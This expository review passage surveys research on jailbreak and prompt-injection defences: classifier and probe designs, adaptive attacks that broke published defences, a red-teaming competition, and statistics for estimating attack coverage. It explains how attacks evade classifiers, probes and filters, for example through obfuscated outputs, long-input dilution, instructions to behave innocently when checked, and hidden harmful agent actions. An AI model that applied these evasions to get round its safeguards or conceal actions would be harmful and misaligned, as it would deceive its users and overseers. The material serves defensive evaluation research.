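*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing at Anthropic revealed in separate input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a long harmless text and asks the model to put them together, so the input classifier receives only the pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply. For example, a pupil could tell the tutor to write every number as a fruit, and the reply would look like a shopping list to the output classifier.

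These attacks also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent, and another lowered it to 49 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues take this difference as a sign that attackers could find versions that reduce capability less. That is consistent with the small losses Zhu and colleagues found in stronger models.

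To fix this, the researchers used an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. The shopping list is easier to recognise as an answer when the classifier also has the pupil's instruction about fruit. The exchange classifier worked better but took 50 per cent more computation, so the researchers added a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10 per cent of them to a larger one. The small classifier's false alarms do no harm to users because they only send an exchange to the larger classifier and never trigger a refusal.

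The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. The model has already calculated these, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

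The probe's training loss also deals better with the problem of harmless openings. The researchers average its raw score over 16 consecutive tokens to get a smoothed score *z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>, then weight the penalty at token *t* by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

With τ at 1, the value used in the experiments, a passage scoring 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one scoring −4. In a play where the teacher reads out the answer key, the high-scoring part dominates the loss, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless play, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly.

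In use, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores. The combination caught more attacks than either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than a second text classifier's scores did, so the probe and the classifier were less likely to miss the same attacks. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* lacked this independence.

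The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Relative computation | Refusals in production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
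| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well established. The gain in robustness is much less certain because it is estimated from so few jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the one with two classifiers, the chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries would be about 48 per cent. If it were no better than the oldest design, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The researchers also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns.

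In about 1,736 hours of testing, no participant found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Participants found none for the system with two classifiers either, but experts outside the rewards programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper reports no such attempt on the final system.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. But their version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement came either before the changes they describe or from a different way of measuring.

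### Google's probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind also uses probes in its products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes examine only inputs. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on unfamiliar kinds of input, especially very long ones.

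The simplest probe averages a score over all *n* tokens of the prompt:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}x_j,$$

where *x*<sub>*j*</sub> holds the activations at token *j* and *w* the learned weights. Gemini accepts about a million tokens. If someone hides a request of 100 tokens in 900,000 tokens of ordinary program code, the request contributes one part in 9,000 to the average and practically disappears.

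Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues call this kind of probe MultiMax. But a million-token prompt has a million chances to produce a high score by accident. The design they selected computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, with more weight on tokens the probe has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest average. The table shows the percentage of attacks each method missed and the percentage of long harmless prompts it flagged. The last row shows the results for an ordinary language model instructed to classify the prompt.

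| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 7.8 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
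| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

A probe with a learned weighted average missed only 1.3 per cent of long attacks when the researchers trained it on long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. The better design missed almost as few without training on any long prompts. In this case, a developer could cover an unfamiliar type of input by working out why the probe failed, instead of generating more data.

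That did not work for disguised requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each harmful request as a story, and another model checked that the result still drew a harmful reply. An elaborate method like PAIR, which uses repeated feedback, was not significantly better than writing one story per request. The selected probe missed 42.5 per cent of these attacks, and the much more expensive language model missed a fifth. Multi-turn attacks also remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included some.

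Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the language model only when the probe gave an uncertain result, which was for about 8 per cent of prompts. The combination had a lower error score than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The score penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Google has used the findings in the probes that now guard Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which Nasr and colleagues have used to break other filters.

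## How trained defences fare against attacks they have not seen

A claim that a trained model resists attacks can mean that it blocks attacks somebody has already written, that new attacks take more attempts to succeed (say, 200 instead of ten), or that new attacks never succeed. Testing a model on a static set of attacks can only show whether it blocks known ones, but researchers have often presented a low attack success rate on such a set as evidence that new attacks will fail too.

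### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack: GCG's gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, the evolutionary search described earlier, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they ran only the attacks they expected to work best.

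The attacker model had access to how each defence worked in the original paper. In each of a session's five rounds, it wrote or revised an attack, then received the reply and a score. It ran 32 sessions for each test case, and GRPO updated its weights from the results.

The attacks defeated all three defences that rely on training. The attacker model got past StruQ in every case tested and past circuit breakers on 100 per cent of HarmBench requests. The evolutionary search succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents.

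The attacker model also defeated two defences of other kinds. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, and gradient search did almost as well. Data Sentinel tests whether an input distracts a detector model from repeating a secret key. The attacker model got past this check and made the target do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

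The researchers ran the search against the other seven defences in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasise the user's request. Protect AI's detector, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and treats any tool call the agent repeats as the result of an injection. The table gives attack success rates for one fixed attack template and for the search, which could use up to 800 queries per scenario. It also shows how many of the users' tasks the agent completed.

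| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
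| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios. Testing a defence on GPT-5 Mini with only that template could therefore have produced an attack success rate of zero even if the defence was useless.

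Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. The table clearly supports this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47 per cent of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75 per cent without it. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, even if results vary a good deal between runs of the search.

PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 71 per cent, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74 per cent without a filter. Like Anthropic's first classifiers, PIGuard may resist attacks partly because it blocks so much.

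### Why fixed attacks give narrow protection

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to how researchers build the defences. Most train a model on a fixed collection of known attacks and rely on it to generalise to new ones. The existing collections are small, so the model can easily overfit to them. An overfitted model can still block the attacks it was trained on, but attackers look for attacks it misses, and these will always differ from those in the collection.

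The researchers make one exception, for adversarial training that searches for new attacks inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did with image classifiers. They say that even this protects only against attacks within the space the search explored.

This explanation does not fit every defence on the list. Circuit breaking trains on harmful outputs rather than a collection of attacks, and it still failed completely. Data Sentinel did use a min-max objective, with attacks that adapt during training, but the attacker model bypassed it too. The qualification about the space of attacks could explain both Data Sentinel's failure and R2D2's weakness against PAIR.

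GPT-5.6 falls partly under the exception, because GPT-Red developed its attacks against defenders that were also learning. None of the 12 defences involved an attacker model trained at close to that scale. Their failure is a reason to test GPT-5.6 independently with adaptive attacks, but it does not predict the result.

### What unlimited effort shows

The study deliberately gives the attacker plenty of computing power because it tests whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A defence that fails this test does not stop new attacks, but it might still make them so difficult that few people try them, which would be useful in practice.

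Most of these defences seem to have added little work for this attacker, judging by the query counts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, they raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 13 to between 14 and 46. With GPT-5 Mini, the median was between 38 and 110, compared with 58 for the undefended model. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed. An attacker with a very modest budget could have paid for most of these searches, so the assumption of unlimited effort mattered less than it might seem.

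But the search had information that outsiders usually lack. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether a new wording had come closer to getting through. Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 as the target, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95 per cent of the time with them. With those details, it found that an injection could tell the agent to behave innocently whenever it was only summarising a file, which is the agent's task in MELON's second run.

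An attacker who plants a prompt injection on a web page may never learn how a stranger's AI assistant responded to it, and a provider may suspend an account that makes hundreds of failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues did not model such countermeasures, but they do consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### People against automated search

The human participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an AgentDojo task with a target model and sometimes a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep improving attacks that already worked. People and the search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while in each one at least one person succeeded.

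This comparison favours the people because it sets the best result from up to several hundred participants against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, but the search did better than the other two participants. A few restarts of the search might well have closed the gap. Still, a developer who relied on one run would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses that people found.

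Surprisingly, in the challenge with PromptGuard, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the filter than without it on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. Participants did not know whether a defence was active, and they may have perfected their attacks on the unprotected version before trying the protected one. MELON did make attacks harder for people. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1 per cent of attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. Each of these comparisons covers only one task, so the results might differ on others.

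### A competition in hidden prompt injections

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, public competition that tested the models themselves. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for their developers, ran the contest with partners including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. This is probably the 2025 competition whose scenarios OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red.

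The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 agents that write code, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment, and had to use it to make the agent take a specific harmful action. For example, an email might make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract as read, so that its user misses the deadline.

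In nearly all scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. Users mostly read an agent's final answer rather than the log of its actions, so an attack that is visible in the answer does less damage. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack needed more than 7 on each.

Participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, but the agent had only one turn to respond. The organisers asked providers to switch off any separate filters, so the results show how well the models alone resisted attack. Most models also ran without extended reasoning.

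In the two main rounds, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. Every model fell at least some of the time:

- Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 per cent, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 per cent and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 per cent.
- The GPT-5 models also did clearly better than most of the others, a group that included Meta SecAlign, the model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.
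- Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5 per cent, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds.

Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on generated injections, and its own adaptive tests had shown a large improvement over Gemini 2.0. The training may have helped a great deal and still left the model more vulnerable than its competitors. Part of the gap comes from computer use, where 16.2 per cent of attacks on Gemini succeeded. Google's tests had covered attacks through tools such as email and calendars.

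Models that scored higher on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was too weak to be statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think developers' training methods explain the differences between models better than general capability does. They do not establish which methods matter, so the good results of Claude and GPT-5 cannot be credited to training on generated attacks in particular.

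They describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. This is only partly right, because the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a persistent expert could do much better than the average.

### Which attacks carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked 0 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent on Sonnet 4.5.

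Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that an attack strong enough to beat the hardest target will usually beat easier ones. Participants also adapted attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which probably inflated the transfer rates.

Either way, the result agrees with the earlier transfer tests of PAIR and GCG, in which attacks from weak models rarely worked on well-defended ones. Attacks found on a robust model are much rarer, but they could help protect many other models.

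Some attacks also worked across tasks. One participant wrote 63 very similar attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. They succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The most successful of 27 broader strategies was the fake chain of thought, which GPT-5.6 later learned to resist. This strategy worked in 4.3 per cent of attempts, only slightly more often than the average attack.

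The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security evaluations have to keep changing because attackers adapt their techniques to particular targets and defences. Gray Swan therefore plans to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models.

### Automated jailbreaks of newer Claude models

The competition covered prompt injection and models from 2025. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers jailbreaks of newer models. It tests Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 added later, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, which range from insults and bad financial advice to malware and child exploitation.

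Open models without refusal training wrote the attacks, using four families of methods:

- Fixed disguises from h4rm3l, such as ciphers, role-play templates and requests split into pieces. Franco applied six of these to every request.
- Persuasive rewriting, in which the attacker model reframes the request once, for instance with an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.
- PAIR, with up to 12 rounds of revision in each of eight parallel conversations.
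- TAP, with a tree up to three levels deep.

During the attacks, a judge flagged apparent successes, which a panel of five models from different companies then reviewed. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five models classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| Persuasive rewriting | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
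| PAIR (some categories only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, succeeding 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5 in 46,956 attempts on each. This shows that these models have learned to resist well-known disguises in their usual form. Franco also takes it as strong evidence that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models, but the test does not quite support that. Franco tried six standard disguises and, unlike Doumbouya and colleagues, did not search for stronger combinations, and ciphers still helped some participants succeed in Anthropic's public challenge.

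The study attributes most of the remaining successes to adaptive search. However, roughly half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, before the attacker model had seen a reply. Many requests seem to have needed only a plausible reframing and a few tries. The way a request is disguised may matter more than whether the search is adaptive, since these models handle encoded requests well but are worse at handling requests that are given an innocent-looking purpose.

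### Refusals, judges and a new release

Fable 5 appears to be the most robust of the three models partly because it often returns nothing. It replied to only 56.1 per cent of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 76.4 per cent for Fable 5.1. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, the success rates were much closer, at 9.7 per cent for Fable 5, 10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 12.1 per cent for Fable 5.1.

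An empty reply still protects against misuse, so the lower overall rate is a real improvement. But Franco tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show how often Fable 5 also returns nothing to harmless ones. If it often does, its robustness comes with over-refusal.

The figures also depend heavily on the judges. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority vote of three judges. It reported rates of 11.5 per cent for the strongest search against Opus 4.8 and 6.1 per cent against Fable 5. In total, it counted 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, which the five-judge panel reduced to 1,315 and 620. If all five judges had to agree, the combined rate for TAP and persuasion against Opus 4.8 would fall from 5.8 to 1.4 per cent. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, so that ranking is more reliable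 than any of the percentages. Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand.

A new release may lose resistance to a known kind of attack while it improves elsewhere, which matters most for developers who expect robustness to accumulate. Persuasive rewriting, a published method that needs no feedback from the target, succeeded 0.42 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent against Fable 5.1. TAP's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent between the same two models.

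The size of the loss is uncertain because Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. An attacker that writes better prompts could greatly help a method that gets only one attempt. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates by a similar amount, but persuasion and tree search may not benefit equally. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

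If robustness can fall between releases, old test results are weak evidence about a new model. Neither Franco nor the competition tested GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the models keep changing. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The Astra card includes sections on static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection.

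### Costlier attacks and stopped attacks

The best evidence that new attacks have become harder to find comes from the competition, where participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, successes against every model accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

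Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, describes a similar trend in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). He said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to jailbreak in the company's first contest, in September 2024, but that skilled participants could usually do it within about a day. He said models had since become substantially more robust, but he gave no current figure, and his company works for those developers. He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, partly because agents take more technical skill to set up and test. Some of the added difficulty therefore comes from the kind of system being attacked rather than from better defences.

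A defence that makes each successful attack take a lot of work protects less well if attackers can share what they find. The participant with the simulated control panel may have worked for hours on the first version, but each further scenario needed only small changes. A jailbreak that takes an expert a week to find could take the next person a minute to reuse, unless the developer notices and responds in time.

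None of these studies shows that a trained model can stop new attacks in general. The closest result is that Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Each scenario had about 320 attempts. If every attempt had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, only about seven scenarios would be expected to have no successful attack, so some scenarios were harder to attack than others. But 320 failures are still compatible with a success rate of almost 1 per cent in any one of the 24.

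Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their attacks were bound to fail against it in most of the chosen scenarios. In these systems, the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. If a user asks for a summary of a bread recipe, the agent plans to open the page and write the summary, and an instruction injected into the page cannot add a step that sends an email. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. The injected instruction could still make the summary praise the flour, since writing the summary is part of the plan. The method also doesn't suit tasks where the agent has to read a message before it can decide what to do.

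## Whether generated attacks can cover the attack space

Since trained defences keep failing against new attacks, a developer might try to generate so many attacks that few new ones are left. Whether that could work depends on what the collection has to cover. Coverage is the share of possible attacks that a generated collection represents. A developer could measure it in strings of text, techniques, harmful goals, or weaknesses inside the model.

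### Strings, techniques, goals and weaknesses

No collection can cover the strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of texts exactly 20 tokens long is

$$100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}.$$

A program that had tested a billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> of the 10<sup>100</sup> possible texts. Most of the rest are gibberish, but even if only one in 10<sup>50</sup> made sense, there would be 10<sup>50</sup> sensible texts. This would matter less if models responded the same way to all versions of an attack, because testing one play about question 7 could then cover all the others.

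Techniques are a much smaller set, and a developer can at least list the known ones. But any coverage figure depends on the list used, and the counts from a single source ranged from 912 to 13,311. Techniques can also be combined, and the case worked out earlier had 8.9 trillion combinations.

Developers have more control over goals, because they decide what to forbid. They may not need attacks on every goal either. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained attacker models on eight forbidden requests about weapons, explosives and drugs, then tested them on 39 others. Two methods that use a weakened version of the target to help the attacker learn succeeded in 44 to 63 per cent of attempts on the held-out requests. If attacks carry over this well between related goals, defences may too, but the study did not test that. Padmakumar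 and colleagues had found much less carry-over, perhaps because their goals were more varied. Prompt injection goals are also far more open-ended, since almost anything an agent can do is harmful in the wrong circumstances.

Covering internal weaknesses would be the most useful if many attacks exploit the same few, and some evidence suggests they do. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* examined 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models and found that attacks transferred better between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found a single direction in a small model's activations that separated harmful replies from harmless ones fairly well. A developer might guard that direction instead of listing attacks, which is roughly the idea behind circuit breaking. However, circuit breaking failed against adaptive attacks. Many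 of GPT-Red's attacks on one defender also did not work on the others, so some weaknesses seem particular to each model. Nobody has a complete list of a model's weaknesses, so nobody can calculate what share of them a collection of attacks covers.

### What 10,000 failed attacks show

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 attacks on the homework tutor and all of them fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

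$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.03 per cent, or 300 successes per million similar attempts. If the true rate equalled the bound, the next 10,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. Lowering the bound to 30 per million would take about 100,000 attempts with no successes.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes this point about attacks that try many versions of a prompt and keep the first success. Repeated attempts differ only if the attack, the target or its defence is partly random. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In its main tests, this ratio was 0.97 to 1.

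The bound also requires the attacks to be independent, not just distinct. If the 10,000 attacks are 50 rewordings each of 200 pairings of request and technique, and all the rewordings of a pairing succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect made only 200 attempts. The upper bound is then 1.5 per cent, about 50 times as high as with 10,000 independent attacks.

A different estimate deals with techniques the sample has missed. Suppose the developer sorts the 10,000 attacks by technique and finds 40 techniques that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will show a new technique is

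$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{40}{10{,}000}=0.4\text{ per cent},$$

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of techniques seen once. The sample only just caught these techniques, so their number gives an idea of how much it missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. It came to attacks on language models by way of software testing. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program, and testers use the estimate to judge whether further inputs are likely to reveal new behaviour.

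The 0.4 per cent is a share of future attacks, not of techniques, so it could come from a single missing technique or from thousands of very rare ones. Like the zero-failure bound, the figure assumes independent samples, but many attacker models adjust each attempt based on the last.

### Why the estimates don't apply to an attacker

Both estimates describe the program that generated the sample. If that program, the generator, writes attack *a* with probability *G*(*a*), and the attack works with probability *s*(*a*), the success rate that the developer measures is

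$$r_G=\sum_a G(a)\,s(a).$$

A bound of 0.03 per cent on *r*<sub>*G*</sub> allows for an attack that always works, as long as the generator writes it no more than three times in 10,000. If the tutor gives away any answer when a pupil asks for it as a crossword, and the generator writes a crossword once in a million attempts, a sample of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including one. A pupil who has heard about the crossword can use it every time and always get the answer.

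If an attacker is never more than *k* times as likely as the generator to send any given attack, the attacker's success rate is at most *k* times *r*<sub>*G*</sub>. When *k* is 10, the bound rises from 0.03 per cent to 0.3 per cent. When *k* is above about 3,300, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is useless, as it is for the pupil with the crossword, where *k* is a million.

The Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation, and mode collapse makes it worse. If an attacker model writes only plays, no technique occurs exactly once in its output, so the estimated chance of a new technique is zero. This is correct for that model but useless for predicting what other attackers might do.

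Burzyński and colleagues' other experiment shows how far two generators can differ. They took an attacker model with 9 billion parameters, trained it lightly so that it would agree to write attacks, and had it attack two open models thousands of times. They then selected eight requests on which it had never succeeded, four for each target. For example, no success in 3,000 attempts would put the upper bound on its success rate at 0.1 per cent.

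They then trained a separate attacker for each request. They first changed the target's weights to suppress its refusals, so that some early attacks would succeed. Each time the attacker's average score reached a threshold, they removed part of the change, until the attacker faced the original model. The trained attackers succeeded in 26 to 61 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, depending on the request, and in under 1 to 50 per cent against Google's Gemma 4 31B without reasoning.

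Ordinary reinforcement learning against the unmodified target succeeded on only one of the eight requests. A developer who had tried both sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore have concluded that the other seven were safe. Results also varied between runs of the same method. On one request, one run against Gemma found nothing, while another succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts. A developer can reduce this problem by using several generators and running each several times, but the estimates will still apply only to those generators.

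### Do new jailbreaks reuse old skills?

Covering the attack space would be more realistic if attackers rarely invented new techniques. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that new jailbreaks largely recombine a limited set of skills. Ma and colleagues describe the work as breaking jailbreaks down into reusable components and using these to characterise attacks it has not seen. If this is right, a developer could prepare a model for attacks that nobody has written yet by training it on combinations of the components.

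The natural test is to derive the skills from older attacks and check how well they describe later ones. A good result would be encouraging, because it would mean that attackers had added few skills since. It wouldn't show that a developer could have generated the later attacks, because describing an attack after seeing it is much easier than producing it beforehand. A skill as broad as "make the request look legitimate" fits almost any jailbreak but does little to help a developer write the next one.

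Even a list of only 100 skills allows about 4.1 million combinations of up to four skills, ignoring order and wording. A developer could sample a good part of these, unlike the strings, but could not tell from the list which combinations work. Later attacks that the skills fail to describe also matter, even if they are few, because an attacker can choose to use only those.

Ma and colleagues' experiment, RedDarwin, supports the argument about recombination. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had a coding agent improve them, using feedback from four target models. Revising single methods raised their average success rate from 18.8 to 47.3 per cent. One method, which replaces words with emojis, rose from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent when the agent embedded the emojis in a puzzle and a story. A defence that had stopped the original method had evidently not removed the underlying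 weakness. When the agent combined two methods, the result beat the better of the two by 10.7 points on average.

The agent also proposed ten attacks without being assigned an existing method to start from. These succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time on the development requests, so the original 47 methods did not include every attack that works. But on new requests and seven models, three of which were not used in development, the three best new attacks averaged about 72 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the three best combinations. It is also hard to tell how new the ten attacks are, because the agent could read all the existing methods while it worked.

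Developers may find it more worrying that old methods still work well in new combinations. Coding agents that could choose freely among RedDarwin's attacks, with ten queries per request, succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80 per cent against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single automated judge scored the results, though it agreed well with people on a sample. RedDarwin built mostly on published methods that the models' developers could also have used, so even if new jailbreaks mostly recombine known methods, training has not yet covered those combinations.

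### Success that rises with the number of attempts

A list of techniques would also not show that a model's resistance to a technique can depend on the number of attempts. Best-of-N, which repeats a request with random changes to its spelling and capital letters, would be a single entry. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested it on 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each, and checked every apparent success by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 per cent of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. With the random changes, the attack succeeded on 41 per cent within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. Against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, it succeeded on 52 per cent.

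The success rate roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate after *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would reach about 93 per cent after a million attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to predict the results after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions tended to be too low for models with high final success rates.

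The successes were partly luck. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again, only about 30 per cent of the replies were harmful on average. They also found no pattern that separated the changes that worked from those that didn't. The changes did matter, though, because sending the plain request 500 times worked much less often. Testing one wording of an attack therefore doesn't show how the model responds to the others, and a single attempt isn't enough to show how it responds even to that wording. A model trained on the successful versions may learn little about why they succeeded.

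Biroli disputes the power law. He tested small open models on 400 harmful requests, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than changing its spelling. In the two models he tested with 10,000 attempts, the exponent kept changing. With an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts leaves 79 per cent of the remaining requests unbroken, while with an exponent of 2 it leaves 1 per cent. In one test, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, so a power law fitted to the early attempts would have greatly underestimated how many requests the attack would break.

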